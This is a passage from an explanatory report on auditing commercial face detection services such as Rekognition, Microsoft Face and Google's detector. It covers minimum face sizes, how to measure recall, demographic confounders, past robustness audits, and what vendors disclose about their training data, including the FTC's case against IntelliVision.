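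For video, AWS gives a minimum face size of about 36 pixels in a full-HD frame and 1/7 of the shorter side, or about 34 pixels, at 320 × 240. This nearly constant pixel limit suggests that Rekognition does little or no resizing between those resolutions. AWS also recommends larger faces for images above 1920 × 1080, possibly because Rekognition shrinks those images to about that size. If so, a 32-pixel limit would become 32 × 6000/1920 = 100 pixels in a photograph 6,000 pixels wide.

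These inferences are weak because the first set of figures concerns video and the second concerns face matching. AWS illustrates resizing with object labels, and face detection may use different ranges. AWS also does not disclose whether it enlarges small images, or whether an image's width, height or area determines the range. An outsider can fill some of these gaps by measurement.

### Separating an absolute limit from a relative one

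Two series of tests can distinguish a limit in pixels from a limit relative to the image. In the first, the auditor keeps the image at 1920 × 1080 and shrinks the face in steps, for example from 100 pixels to 12. In the second, the auditor keeps the face at the same number of pixels and enlarges the image by adding background. The auditor then repeats the first series at each image size to measure the limit at that size.

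The table shows the expected limits for a model that needs a 32-pixel face, under three resizing rules. All the images have the same shape.

| Resizing rule | Image 960 px wide | 1920 px | 3840 px | 5760 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 px | 32 px | 32 px | 32 px |
| Shrink images wider than 1920 px | 32 px | 32 px | 64 px | 96 px |
| Resize every image to 1920 px | 16 px | 32 px | 64 px | 96 px |

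If the results match the second row, the width at which the limit starts to rise reveals the service's undisclosed maximum. If a service has several ranges, as AWS's wording suggests its service does, the limit might jump at several widths. Repeating the tests with upright images would show whether width, height or area matters, which Microsoft leaves unclear for its own limit.

Each image should contain one face, because some services return only the largest face by default. It should include the person's hair, neck and shoulders, since the detector may rely on them. The face's position should vary by a few pixels from image to image, because a small face that lines up with the detector's grid is easier to find than one between two cells. Saving the images as PNG files avoids adding compression artifacts. The auditor should measure face size with hand-drawn boxes.

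The auditor also needs a rule for deciding whether a returned box counts as a detection. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, tested a detector of construction workers and required an overlap of at least 0.5 with the true box. *RoboCap-10k* (2026), which presents a dataset of video from worker-worn cameras, uses 0.3 for its hardest faces. Knott and colleagues used 0.2 to pair the boxes that different services drew around the same face. If a service draws a 24-pixel box centred on a 16-pixel face, the overlap is 256/576, or 0.44, so the face counts as missed at a threshold of 0.5 but found at 0.3 or 0.2. A low threshold suits this test better because the aim is to learn whether the service found the face, not how tightly it drew the box. The auditor can use images without faces to measure how often the service returns false detections.

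### Fitting a curve

Recall usually rises with face size along an S-shaped curve. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) reports a similar measurement for a traffic camera, with recall as a continuous function of an object's area at the network's input resolution. An auditor of a commercial service does not know that resolution and has to use pixels in the submitted image. One suitable formula is

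recall = c / (1 + (s₅₀/s)ᵇ)

where s is the face size, c is the recall for very large faces, s₅₀ is the size at which recall is half of c, and b sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose the best fit has c = 1, s₅₀ = 24 pixels and b = 7. Recall is then 22% at 20 pixels, 50% at 24, 83% at 30 and 95% at about 37. A vendor could defend 24 pixels as the minimum because the service detects half of the faces at that size, or 37 because detection becomes fairly reliable there, so the auditor should report both.

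If c is below 0.95, no face size reaches 95% recall. This can easily happen with everyday photographs, since Google's recall was below 0.95 in every band of face size. The auditor can use clear frontal portraits to make the problem less likely, or report c and the face size at which recall reaches 95% of c.

If the service filters out boxes below a set size, recall drops abruptly and the service never returns a box smaller than that size, however many small faces the auditor sends. The limit more likely comes from the model if recall declines gradually and the service still returns a few very small boxes.

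### Comparing groups

The auditor can fit a separate curve for each demographic group and compare the 50% and 95% sizes. Reliable comparisons take many faces. Suppose that, at 32 pixels, a service detects 90% of 400 faces in one group and 85% of 400 faces in another. The difference is 0.05, and its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty due to chance, is

√(0.90 × 0.10/400 + 0.85 × 0.15/400) ≈ 0.023

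The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 9.6 percentage points, so the test barely rules out equal recall. If the true gap were 5 points, a test of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about 57% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 680 faces per group. Google's model card shows results only for categories with more than 400 faces, a sample size that can reveal large gaps but not measure small ones precisely.

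The 400 faces must belong to 400 different people. Ten sizes of one portrait do not count as ten independent faces, because a person whose face is hard to detect at 40 pixels is probably also hard to detect at 36. Agarwal and colleagues had a similar problem with several workers in the same scene, so they estimated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole scenes. An auditor can sample people in the same way, keeping all the versions of each portrait together.

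Differences in pose or lighting can also look like an effect of size. Agarwal and colleagues found that recall was about 29 percentage points lower for simulated workers who were kneeling or bending than for those who were standing. Crouching workers take up fewer pixels vertically, but this explained only part of the gap. About 18 points remained when the researchers shrank the standing figures to the same height, and about 25 remained when they enlarged the crouching figures instead. In a face audit, a group whose portraits include more turned heads could similarly have lower recall at every size.

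In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled 16,256 photographs from WIDER FACE with the perceived ethnicity and sex of each face. They excluded images with extremely small, blurred or hidden faces because such faces might be more common in some groups than in others. The size cutoff was 0.15% of the image's area, or a square about 56 pixels wide in a 1920 × 1080 image. That cutoff would exclude faces at most of the vendors' stated minimum sizes. An auditor can keep small faces in the test and still treat the groups alike by shrinking every group's portraits to the same set of sizes.

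### Shrunken faces and distant faces

A shrunken portrait usually has less noise and blur than a face photographed from far away. When software shrinks a face from 200 pixels wide to 25 by averaging, each new pixel combines 64 old ones, which cuts random sensor noise to about an eighth. A motion blur 4 pixels wide shrinks to half a pixel. A face that is 25 pixels wide when the camera records it keeps all its noise and blur, and compression may then remove some of the little detail it has. The minimum face size measured on shrunken portraits is therefore likely to be smaller than the minimum for distant faces.

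Models can rank differently on artificially shrunk faces than on faces that were already small when photographed. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a compact face recognition model on images shrunk to different sizes. On artificially shrunk test faces, the version trained at 28 pixels was the most accurate, at 80.7%, compared with 78.9% for the version trained on full-size images. They also tested the models on TinyFace, a collection of naturally small faces, and scored how highly each model ranked the correct matches. The 28-pixel version came last with 49.3, behind the version trained on full-size images with 52.6 and the 56-pixel version with 54.7.

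Luevano and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the blur, noise and compression that simple shrinking does not reproduce. They studied recognition and the choice of training images, so the effect on a detection test may be larger or smaller. Two methods of reducing training images to 28 pixels and enlarging them again led to different accuracies, 78.8% and 80.7%, so an auditor should use one method throughout and report it.

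Auditors can add artificial noise and blur to shrunken faces, but services differ in which defects they tolerate. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google and three academic ones under 15 kinds of artificial corruption, each at five strengths. The test took more than 5 million images and cost $17,508. On one of the four datasets, noise was the hardest type of corruption for every detector except Google's, which did best on pixelated images and worst on simulated snow. Dooley and colleagues compared each result with the same detector's output for the clean image, so a face that the detector missed in both versions did not count as an error.

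Even realistic noise does not reproduce every difficulty of distant faces. *RoboCap-10k* describes workplace video in which faces can be small and blurred by head motion, partly hidden by tools, or distorted near the edge of a wide-angle lens. Off-the-shelf detectors miss many of these faces, so the team trained its own. The team reported recall separately for the smallest faces and for faces in the outer quarter of the image, which makes it easier to tell a size problem from a lens problem.

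A second, smaller test with real distant faces can measure the error in the shrinking test. The auditor photographs volunteers at measured distances with one camera. If the camera records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, a face 16 centimetres wide is about 53 pixels wide at 5 metres, 33 at 8 metres and 27 at 10 metres. Suppose the service detects 90% of the volunteers' portraits after the auditor shrinks their faces to 33 pixels wide, but 70% of the same people photographed at 8 metres. The shrinking test then overstates recall by 20 percentage points for that camera and lighting.

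Working with volunteers also avoids guessing people's demographic groups from tiny faces. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) found that people who matched faces with 10 pixels between the pupils were right only 50.7% of the time, about the same as chance. At 5 pixels they were right 35.9% of the time, yet their average confidence was 70.7%. Judging someone's age or ethnicity is a different task, but annotators may be similarly overconfident about it. Volunteers can describe themselves, and the auditor can apply the same labels to their photographs at every distance.

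## How does a minimum face size change what an audit finds?

A service with a minimum face size does not detect faces smaller than that, so an accuracy figure that covers only detected faces leaves them out. If more of one group's faces fall below the minimum, the figure will not show that the service missed more of that group.

In a hypothetical test with 1,000 faces in each of two groups, a service detects 95% of the faces in group A and 80% in group B. It classifies 98% of the detected faces correctly in both groups.

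| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | 50 | 200 |
| Detected but classified wrongly | 19 | 16 |
| Detected and classified correctly | 931 | 784 |
| Accuracy among detected faces | 98% | 98% |
| End-to-end accuracy | 93.1% | 78.4% |

The service is equally accurate for both groups on the faces it detects, but people in group B are about three times as likely to get a wrong answer or none (21.6% against 6.9%). If an audit counted only wrong answers, group B would appear to fare better, with 16 against 19.

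A vendor can also raise its accuracy among detected faces by detecting fewer of them. Suppose it instead lowers its minimum face size, and the service finds 150 of the 200 missed faces in group B. Small faces are hard to classify, so it gets only 120 of the 150 right. Accuracy among detected faces drops from 98% to 95.2%, while end-to-end accuracy rises from 78.4% to 90.4%. If the vendor published only accuracy among detected faces, the service would appear to have gotten worse.

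### Three treatments of missed faces

An auditor can exclude missed faces, count them as errors or report them separately.

Excluding them makes sense when the question is how well the classifier works on the faces it receives, but it is also easy to do by accident. In the test by Geradts, the default eye-distance setting excluded 22% of the images, mainly small faces in security-camera stills and video. False match rates on stills and video were close to zero for European faces but two to three times the average for Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian faces, while on passport photos they hardly varied between groups. An evaluation with the default setting would therefore have lost many of the images that reveal the disparity.

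One open-source detector also found no face in 14.9% of Geradts's images, and adding another as a backup cut the failures to 3.4%. Geradts recommends that validation reports state the detector's settings and each group's failure-to-enrol rate, which is the share of images from which the system cannot obtain a usable face.

*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) counts missing answers as errors. Microsoft's service returned no gender for 72 images in MORPH, a research collection of face photographs. Of these, 35 showed African-American men, 32 Caucasian men, 4 African-American women and 1 a Caucasian woman. These counts are not rates, so they do not show which group the service missed most often. The study reports 440 errors by Microsoft's service on African-American men. If that total includes the 35 missing answers, they make up 8% of it.

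Counting undetected faces as errors comes closest to what users experience, but it combines detection failures with classification errors. These need different fixes, because a better classifier doesn't help when the detector never found the face. Counting this way also gives a missing answer the same weight as a wrong one. A missing answer matters little when an advertising screen is guessing a viewer's age, but it can lock a customer out during an identity check.

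McDuff, Ma and colleagues (2019) reported the two faults separately in *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*. They trained a model to generate 128 × 128 pixel images of men's and women's faces with four regional appearances, and sent the images to IBM and a smaller vendor, SightEngine. The table shows IBM's results for three of the groups, with end-to-end accuracy calculated from the two error rates.

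| IBM's service | Black | South Asian | Northeast Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces missed | 16.9% | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| Wrong gender | 9.0% | 2.1% | 20.0% |
| End-to-end accuracy | 75.6% | 90.4% | 76.8% |

In the last row, the gender errors are assumed to be shares of the detected faces. If they are shares of all faces, the results fall by at most 1.5 percentage points.

IBM's end-to-end accuracy is almost the same for Black and Northeast Asian faces, but its errors on Black faces were mostly missed detections, while those on Northeast Asian faces were mostly wrong gender classifications. Excluding the missed faces would also have hidden this difference, by giving 91% accuracy for Black faces and 80% for Northeast Asian faces. The images were all the same size, so image size cannot explain the gaps. The rates probably overstate errors in ordinary use, because the sampling method is designed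 to find failures. The paper's discussion also says that both services failed more often on African and South Asian faces, but SightEngine missed no faces in either group.

*FairDeFace* (2025), a framework for evaluating software that disguises faces, likewise calculates a separate detection rate for each demographic group. Reporting detection and accuracy separately is the most useful of the three treatments, because a reader can multiply the detection rate by accuracy among detected faces to get end-to-end accuracy but cannot recover the two figures from their product.

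When a face recognition system misses faces, its false match rate across all attempts falls and its false non-match rate rises. Suppose a system has a false match rate of 0.3% and a false non-match rate of 2% on usable photographs, but cannot find the face in 20% of the photographs that customers submit. Across all attempts, it wrongly accepts 0.24% of different-person pairs, because an undetected face cannot match anyone, and fails to match 21.6% of same-person pairs. A group whose faces the detector often misses could therefore seem to have a low risk of false matches.

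### From pixels to metres

Face size depends mostly on how far people stand from the camera. For a face turned towards an ordinary lens, the width in pixels is

W × w / (2 × d × tan(θ/2))

where W is the width of the image in pixels, w the width of the face in metres, d the distance in metres and θ the camera's horizontal angle of view. With a 1,920-pixel image and a 90-degree view, a face 0.16 m wide measures 153.6/d pixels. The table gives the greatest distance at which such a face meets four of the vendors' figures.

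| Face size | Vendor's figure | 90-degree view | 60-degree view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 px | Microsoft's recommendation for matching | 0.8 m | 1.3 m |
| 80 px | Huawei's limit for detection | 1.9 m | 3.3 m |
| 50 px | AWS's advice on camera setup | 3.1 m | 5.3 m |
| 36 px | Microsoft's limit for detection | 4.3 m | 7.4 m |

With the wider view, faces on the far side of a five-metre room are too small for Microsoft's detector, according to its documentation. A camera with more pixels may not help. At 3840 × 2160, a face is twice as many pixels wide, but Microsoft's minimum also doubles, to 72 pixels, so the greatest distance is still 4.3 m. The customer could avoid this by splitting the large image into smaller ones before sending them.

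### Separating face size from group

If people in one group tend to stand farther from the camera, the service will miss them more often even if it detects faces of the same size equally well in every group. Face size is then a confounder, a factor linked to both the group and the result that can make the group seem to cause the result.

In this example, the service has the same recall for both groups in each band of face size.

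| Face size | Recall in both groups | Faces in group A | Faces in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–49 px | 60% | 200 | 600 |
| 50 px or more | 95% | 800 | 400 |
| Overall recall | | 88% | 74% |

The overall gap is 14 percentage points, but there is no gap within either band. An auditor who saw only the totals might attribute the gap to the detector rather than to a difference in distance.

Both causes can also operate at once. If recall for group B were 50% in the smaller band and 90% in the larger, its overall recall would be 66%, and the gap would be 22 points. An auditor can divide the gap by calculating what group B's recall would be if the service detected its faces as well as group A's faces of the same size. That recall would be 74%, so 8 points come from the detector and 14 from face size. The auditor can also start from group A. If the service detected group A's faces only as well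 as group B's faces of the same size, group A's recall would be 82%, which attributes 6 points to the detector and 16 to size. Both splits are valid, so an auditor should state which group's mix of sizes it uses.

Wide bands can leave some confounding in place. In a band from 30 to 49 pixels, group A's faces might average 45 pixels and group B's 33. On the example curve in the previous section, recall is 98.8% at 45 pixels and 90.3% at 33, so a gap of more than 8 points could appear within the band even though the detector has the same recall for both groups at each face size. Bands therefore need to be narrow where recall changes quickly with size. With enough data, an audit can compare the groups' fitted curves instead of using bands.

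Neither method works if the two groups' face sizes barely overlap. When nearly everyone in group A stands close to the camera and nearly everyone in group B stands far away, no size band contains enough faces from both groups, and the auditor has to collect more images. Faces of equal size can also differ in quality, since a 40-pixel face from an old camera may be blurrier than one from a new camera.

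### When the size difference is part of the harm

Comparing faces of equal size shows whether the detector works equally well across groups, but not whose faces the service will miss when a customer uses it, which is sometimes more important to know.

A child's face 0.12 m wide, seen by the 90-degree camera, shrinks to Microsoft's 36-pixel minimum at 3.2 m, compared with 4.3 m for the adult face. Between those distances, only the adult's face meets the minimum. An audit that compared only faces of equal pixel size could report no difference between children and adults, although the service would miss many more children than adults standing in the same place.

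Camera placement can have the same effect. A landlord might use face detection to open the doors of two buildings, with a 60-degree camera in one and a 90-degree camera in the other. At 5 m, the same resident's face is 53 pixels wide in the first building and 31 in the second. If most tenants in the second building belong to one ethnic group, that group will have more trouble opening the doors. The landlord's choice of camera causes this difference, even if the detector works equally well for every group at a given face size. Adjusting for face size would remove the difference from the audit's results and hide a real disadvantage.

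The adjustment is appropriate when the size difference comes only from how the auditor collected the images. For example, press photographs of one country's politicians might be wider shots than those of another's, which is not evidence of how far people stand from the cameras that customers install. Since it is often unclear where a size difference comes from, an auditor should report recall with and without the adjustment.

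Whether a missed face counts as harm also depends on the use. Missing a face leaves the person worse off when the system controls a door, but it may benefit them when the system is used for surveillance, where the burden may fall on the group with the highest recall.

### Google's recall by face size

Google is unusual in publishing recall by face size. Recall is 0.91 for extreme close-ups, which fill more than half of the image, and 0.94 for "selfies", which fill 10–25%. It is 0.93 in the other four classes, including "crowd", where each face fills less than 1%. In its summary, Google describes performance as better on crowd and group photographs and worse on faces that appear large.

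The classes are based on the share of the image's area that a face fills, so they do not test a limit in pixels, and the result does not rule out problems with small faces. A face 100 pixels square belongs to the "small group" class in a 640 × 480 image and to "crowd" in a 1920 × 1080 one.

The detector could also miss all of the smallest faces and still reach the reported figure for crowds. If 5% of the faces in that class were too small for the detector and it found 98% of the rest, recall would be 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.93. Similarly, Google reports gaps of under 3% between demographic groups on its test sets, but the gaps could be larger among small faces if those were a minority.

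If Google's annotators skipped tiny or blurred faces, the detector could also miss them without lowering its measured recall. Google offers the raw results for download, and an outsider could regroup them by face size in pixels if they include the dimensions of each bounding box.

### A simulated head in 2018

A computer-generated face lets an auditor change one feature while keeping the others constant. *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* describes an experiment of this kind on services from Microsoft, Google, IBM and Face++. The researchers placed a virtual head and torso in a room lit by windows, overhead lights and spotlights. They varied six features: the skin's colour and wrinkles, the head's vertical and sideways angles, and how far the mouth was open and the eyes closed.

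One search chose combinations at random, and another chose them by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to estimate where the detector is likely to fail, tries a promising combination, and then updates the estimate. After 800 samples, the Bayesian search had found 724 failures, 44% more than the random search's 503. The improvement was greatest, at more than 500%, for IBM's service, which missed the fewest faces.

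These counts do not measure how often the services failed on ordinary photographs. The guided search looked for failures, and both methods included poses in which hardly any of the face was visible. The head could turn up to 145 degrees to either side, and beyond 90 degrees mostly the back of it is visible. If the random search drew angles evenly, about 38% of its images showed a head turned more than 90 degrees. Google warns in its model card that its detector might miss faces turned that far.

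The missed faces tended to have darker skin and, to a lesser extent, older skin. The skew was weakest in IBM's results. After 1,000 samples, the difference was apparent in the guided search but not in the random one. This calls for some caution because a guided search returns to places where it has found failures, so a few early misses on a dark-skinned, sharply turned head could lead to many similar ones. However, the services consistently failed more often on darker skin, so an accident of the search is a less likely explanation.

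The paper does not give the size of the rendered faces in pixels. The camera's position was adjustable but not one of the six features, so the camera probably stayed in one place. Since the same head appeared in every skin colour, face size is unlikely to explain the difference between light and dark skin.

How to interpret the result still depends on the width of the face, which the audit left out but could have given in one sentence. If the face was 300 pixels wide, the services failed on large faces that every vendor's documentation covered. If it was 40 pixels wide, it was close to Microsoft's minimum and possibly below that of Face++, and both vendors could have objected to the test.

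Lighting was not among the six features either. In the same light, darker skin produces a darker image, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of skin colour from that of underexposure. This does not excuse the services, because people with dark skin encounter the same problem in real rooms, but better lighting might reduce the gap without any change to the detector.

### Corrupted photographs in 2021 and 2022

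The corruption tests from the previous section first covered only commercial services. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) took 66,662 images from four public collections and made 75 corrupted versions of each by adding noise, blur, simulated weather or digital distortion. They sent the originals and the corrupted versions to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. To limit imbalance, they used at most 1,500 images for any combination of demographic traits.

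Three of the four collections have one main person in each image. Adience and UTKFace contain face photographs, and Casual Conversations contains videos of actors, from which the researchers took single frames. The fourth, MIAP, contains whole scenes, often with several people.

None of the collections came with a box around every face, so the researchers compared the number of faces each service found in the original image with the number it found in a corrupted version. They recorded an error if the numbers differed. The table shows the average error rates for some of the groups.

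| Comparison | Collection | Error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter and darker skin | Casual Conversations | 8.5% and 9.7% |
| Bright and dim light | Casual Conversations | 7.8% and 12.5% |
| Women and men | Casual Conversations | 8.9% and 9.6% |
| Feminine and masculine appearance | Adience | 18.8% and 19.8% |
| Feminine and masculine appearance | MIAP | 13.7% and 15.4% |

On UTKFace, the error rate was about 9.0% for both genders. Older people had higher error rates in every collection. The skin-colour gap was especially wide among men aged 19 to 45, with 27 errors on darker-skinned men for every 20 on lighter-skinned men. The odds of an error were 9% higher for darker skin in bright light, but only 3% higher in dim light.

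Because this measure ignores faces that the service misses in both versions, it can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose each of two groups has 100 portraits. In group A, the service finds 98 of the original faces and 90 after corruption. In group B, it finds 80 and then 76. The recorded error rate is lower for group B (4%) than for group A (8%), even though recall on the corrupted images is also lower for group B (76% versus 90%).

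This problem was probably small for the three collections with one main person per image, since those faces are mostly large and easy to find. Dooley and colleagues put the errors on original images at well under 1%. They must have measured those errors against some other reference, because comparing an original image with itself would show no errors. The risk is greater in MIAP, where some faces may be small or partly hidden.

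The researchers checked their measure by drawing boxes around the faces in 772 images. Changes in the face count correlated strongly (0.91) with precision, the share of a service's detections that are real faces. This supports using the count to measure disruption, but precision does not reflect missed faces, so the check does not show how many faces the services missed in the original images.

The face count is also more likely to change when an image contains more people. If each face has a 5% chance of disappearing after corruption, the chance of an error is 5% for a portrait and about 40% for a scene with ten faces. Groups that appear more often in crowded scenes could therefore have higher error rates for that reason alone. Also, if a service loses a real face and reports a false one, the count stays the same and the researchers record no error.

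In the 2022 version of the study, Dooley and colleagues added three academic detectors and compared the positions of the boxes instead of their number. They scored each corrupted image by average precision at ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95. They still treated the boxes from the original image as correct, so the scores again left out faces that the service had missed in that image.

The new measure also made scores depend on face size. If corruption moves the box around a 200-pixel face by one pixel across and one down, the overlap with the original box is 0.98, and the detection passes all ten thresholds. The same shift on a 20-pixel face reduces the overlap to 0.82, and the detection passes only seven. In images with one face, the scores would be 1.0 and 0.7, although the service found both faces. A group with smaller faces would score worse even if corruption never caused the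 service to miss a face.

The 2022 results were in the same direction as the earlier ones. Of 24 combinations of detector and collection, 19 performed worse for people of masculine appearance, 4 performed worse for people of feminine appearance, and 1 showed no difference. The oldest group always scored below the middle-aged group. On Casual Conversations, the only collection with skin-type labels, all six detectors scored worse on darker skin.

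The gender result surprised the researchers, because earlier audits of facial analysis had found more errors on women. They suggested that head size might be a confounder, since hair can change how much of the image a person's head fills, but they lacked the data to test this. In the 2021 version, the error rate was 19.9% on MIAP images of people past childhood whose gender the annotators could not determine. The researchers noted that these faces might be small or hidden. With hand-drawn boxes around the faces and heads, auditors could test both explanations by comparing error rates within size bands.

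The researchers ran these tests between May and July 2021, so the results describe the services as they were then. They are still good evidence that corruption affected some groups more than others, but they cannot show which groups had the most undetected faces.

### Later audits

Later audits of commercial services have focused more on gender classification and face recognition than on detection. Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, tested the gender predictions of Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ on photographs of 6,579 cricketers from eight countries. They first cropped each photograph to the face with an open-source detector and resized it to 200 × 256 pixels.

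This preparation removes differences in face size between groups. Face++ identified the gender of 99.8% of the men from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies but only 61.3% of the women, and small faces cannot explain that gap. The preparation also prevents the audit from showing whom a minimum face size would exclude. Microsoft's accuracy fell to 51% when the researchers added artificial face masks, but that figure alone does not distinguish wrong predictions from undetected faces.

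The masked images also show how an auditor's own software can cause a selection effect. The tool that added the masks had to find each face first, and it failed on 154 of the 6,579 photographs, so the masked test excluded them. According to the counts that Jaiswal and colleagues published, the masked set lacks 45 of the 533 West Indian men (8.4%) but none of the 1,966 Indian men. If the commercial services also struggle with the faces that the tool missed, the masked test makes them look more accurate on West Indian men than they are.

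## What have vendors disclosed about their training data, and what has come out by other routes?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish very little about the images they used to train their face models. None of them names a dataset, gives the number of images or people, or breaks the data down by age, sex or skin tone. A US regulator and several lawsuits have revealed more, but mainly about a smaller vendor, IntelliVision, and one IBM dataset that Microsoft and Amazon examined and decided not to use.

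### What the documents contain

AWS gives the most detail about its training data, though little of it is specific. In its service card for face matching, AWS mentions "large training datasets that capture many kinds of variation across many individuals", but does not say how many individuals. AWS also says it builds datasets with a diverse range of facial features and skin tones, but not whether it uses them for training or only for testing. The demographic labels it lists, such as gender, age and skin tone, are for test images.

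AWS says in its FAQs that accurate systems need "massive amounts of labeled ground truth data", meaning images marked with the right answers, and that it keeps sourcing new training data. It does not say where the images come from or who labels them. The only figure it gives is the 32-pixel face size.

Rekognition's celebrity recognition feature provides a little evidence about who is in its training data. AWS says it can identify only the celebrities its models have learned to recognise. An auditor could send photographs of 500 politicians and note which ones the service names. A correct name would be good evidence that AWS had trained on pictures of that politician, though not of how many it used or where it got them. A missing name would show less, because celebrities can ask AWS to remove them. The results may not apply to face matching, because its models may have learned from different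 images.

Google describes its test images at length but says only that its training set is "distinct" from the three test collections and comes from different sources. Readers can therefore rule out those three collections as training data, but no others. Google also describes the detector as a network "fine-tuned for face detection". Fine-tuning is further training of a model already trained on other images, so there were probably at least two training collections, one for the original network and one for faces, and Google does not name either.

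Microsoft says in its transparency note that it developed the Face API's models, but does not describe the images used to train them. It warns that it has not "heavily tested" the service with data from people under 18 or over 65. This warning is not evidence of a gap in the training data, because Microsoft could have trained on many children's faces and tested on few. It does show auditors where an independent test would be most useful.

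Microsoft is also vague about some of its test data. Microsoft's *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy* lists theoretical false positive rates, from 1 in 10 at a confidence threshold of 0.1 to 1 in a billion at 0.9, based on "a dataset" that the company does not name. In a 2022 blog post, Microsoft wrote that it was "undertaking responsible data collections" to find and reduce gaps in performance between demographic groups, and that it had consulted anthropologists about variation in faces. Reducing a gap often involves training on new images, so some of the images it collected may have become training data. Microsoft did not say how many images it collected, where they came from or on what terms people agreed to take part.

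For Megvii's Face++, the best evidence comes from outside the company. *Mask-up* (Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee, 2024) tested Face++, AWS, Microsoft and a smaller service, FaceX, on masked faces, and reports that the four "do not disclose any model or training dataset information". That is slightly too strong for AWS, as the table shows.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Customers' uploads, unless they opt out; no others named | Not the three test collections | Not stated |
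| Size | "Large", with "many individuals" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Demographic make-up | "Many kinds of variation" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Consent | An opt-out for customers | Not stated | "Responsible" collections, with no terms given |
| Labelling | Labels exist; no method given | Not stated | Not stated |

*Datasheets for Datasets*, a proposal that Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, provides a standard for judging vendors' disclosures. It asks the creators of a dataset to explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and who maintains it. Its questions include how many items the dataset has, whether it identifies groups such as ages or genders, who collected the data and how they were paid, and whether the people in it consented. None of the three vendors fully answers any of these questions about its training data. Most of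 the answers would take a number or a few sentences, and none would require publishing an image.

### When an auditor's uploads become training data

According to its FAQs, AWS may store the images and videos that customers submit and use them to improve Rekognition and Amazon's other machine-learning products, unless the customer opts out. These uploads are the only source of training images that any of the three companies identifies. AWS does not say how many uploads it has used. If they make up a large share of the training data, that data will resemble what customers send, such as selfies for identity checks or frames from television archives.

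The same clause applies to auditors. Suppose an auditor uploads 5,000 portraits, repeats the test a year later, and finds that recall for one group has risen from 85% to 93%. The service may have improved for everyone in that group, or AWS may have trained the new version on those portraits. To tell the difference, the auditor can leave a random half of the portraits out of the first test and add them in the second. If the service then does equally well on both halves, training on the uploads probably does not explain the improvement.

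Opting out of AWS's use of images for training is simpler before the first upload than asking for deletion afterwards. To opt out, the auditor has to use AWS Organizations, a tool for managing AWS accounts as a group, to apply an "AI services opt-out policy" to the account that will run the test. AWS refers readers of its service card to section 50.3 of its service terms for the contractual wording. Customers can also ask AWS Support to delete images they have already submitted, but AWS does not say whether deletion affects models already trained on them.

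AWS also states that it uses customers' content only "with your consent". Since it may use the images until the customer opts out, it apparently treats not opting out as consent. This consent comes from the customer, and the people in the photographs may not know about it. AWS offers customers sample wording for asking those people's permission to process their biometric data, but the sample covers use "for the purpose of providing the service" and does not mention training. An auditor who photographs volunteers should therefore opt out or ask the volunteers explicitly about training.

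Microsoft says that its face recognition service deletes each image immediately after converting it to a template, its term for the numbers that represent a face, so an auditor's photographs should not end up in a later training set. The statement does not clearly cover requests for detection alone, which create no template. Google promises not to keep images that visitors try out in the demonstration on its model card page, but the promise covers only that demonstration.

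### IntelliVision's "millions of faces"

IntelliVision sold face recognition software for home security systems and smart-home panels. From late 2018 to early 2024, it advertised "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces" on its website. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against deceptive advertising, investigated the claim.

The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that IntelliVision trained its software on images of about 100,000 people and then used technology to create variants of those images. Twenty variants of each person would make two million images, so IntelliVision's other phrase, "millions of images", could have been accurate even if "millions of faces" was not. Variants can help a model handle new angles or lighting, but they add no new people. When a vendor calls its training data "large", an auditor should ask how many different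 people are in it.

The FTC also disputed IntelliVision's claim to have one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. In tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, the company's algorithms were not among the 100 best by false non-match rate as of December 2023, and their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. Anyone could have checked IntelliVision's claims against NIST's public results, but those results did not include the number of people in the training data, which became public through the FTC's case.

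All five commissioners voted for the complaint and the settlement. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the training-data charge "without reservation" but did not want the case to define "bias". Ferguson wrote that equal error rates across groups are only one possible definition, but that a company that leaves the word undefined has to be able to support every reasonable reading of it.

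IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tested the figure of 100,000. The FTC received no public comments on the settlement and announced the final order on 14 January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025).

The FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids IntelliVision to misrepresent its software's accuracy or its performance across groups, and requires the company to support any such claim with reliable tests. IntelliVision must record the source and number of its test images, how many different people they show, and how it modified the images. An auditor would want the same facts about training images, but the order does not require IntelliVision to record or publish them. The order also does not specifically ban false statements about training data, although the FTC had charged IntelliVision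 with making them.

The FTC's order against IntelliVision imposes no fine, but the agency noted when it announced the case that each later violation of a final order can bring a penalty of up to $51,744. The order is due to last 20 years, though the FTC could cancel it sooner. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that in December 2025 the agency cancelled its order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools. This was the first result of a White House instruction to review all FTC orders for undue burdens on AI, and that review could also reach the IntelliVision order.

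### The Diversity in Faces lawsuits

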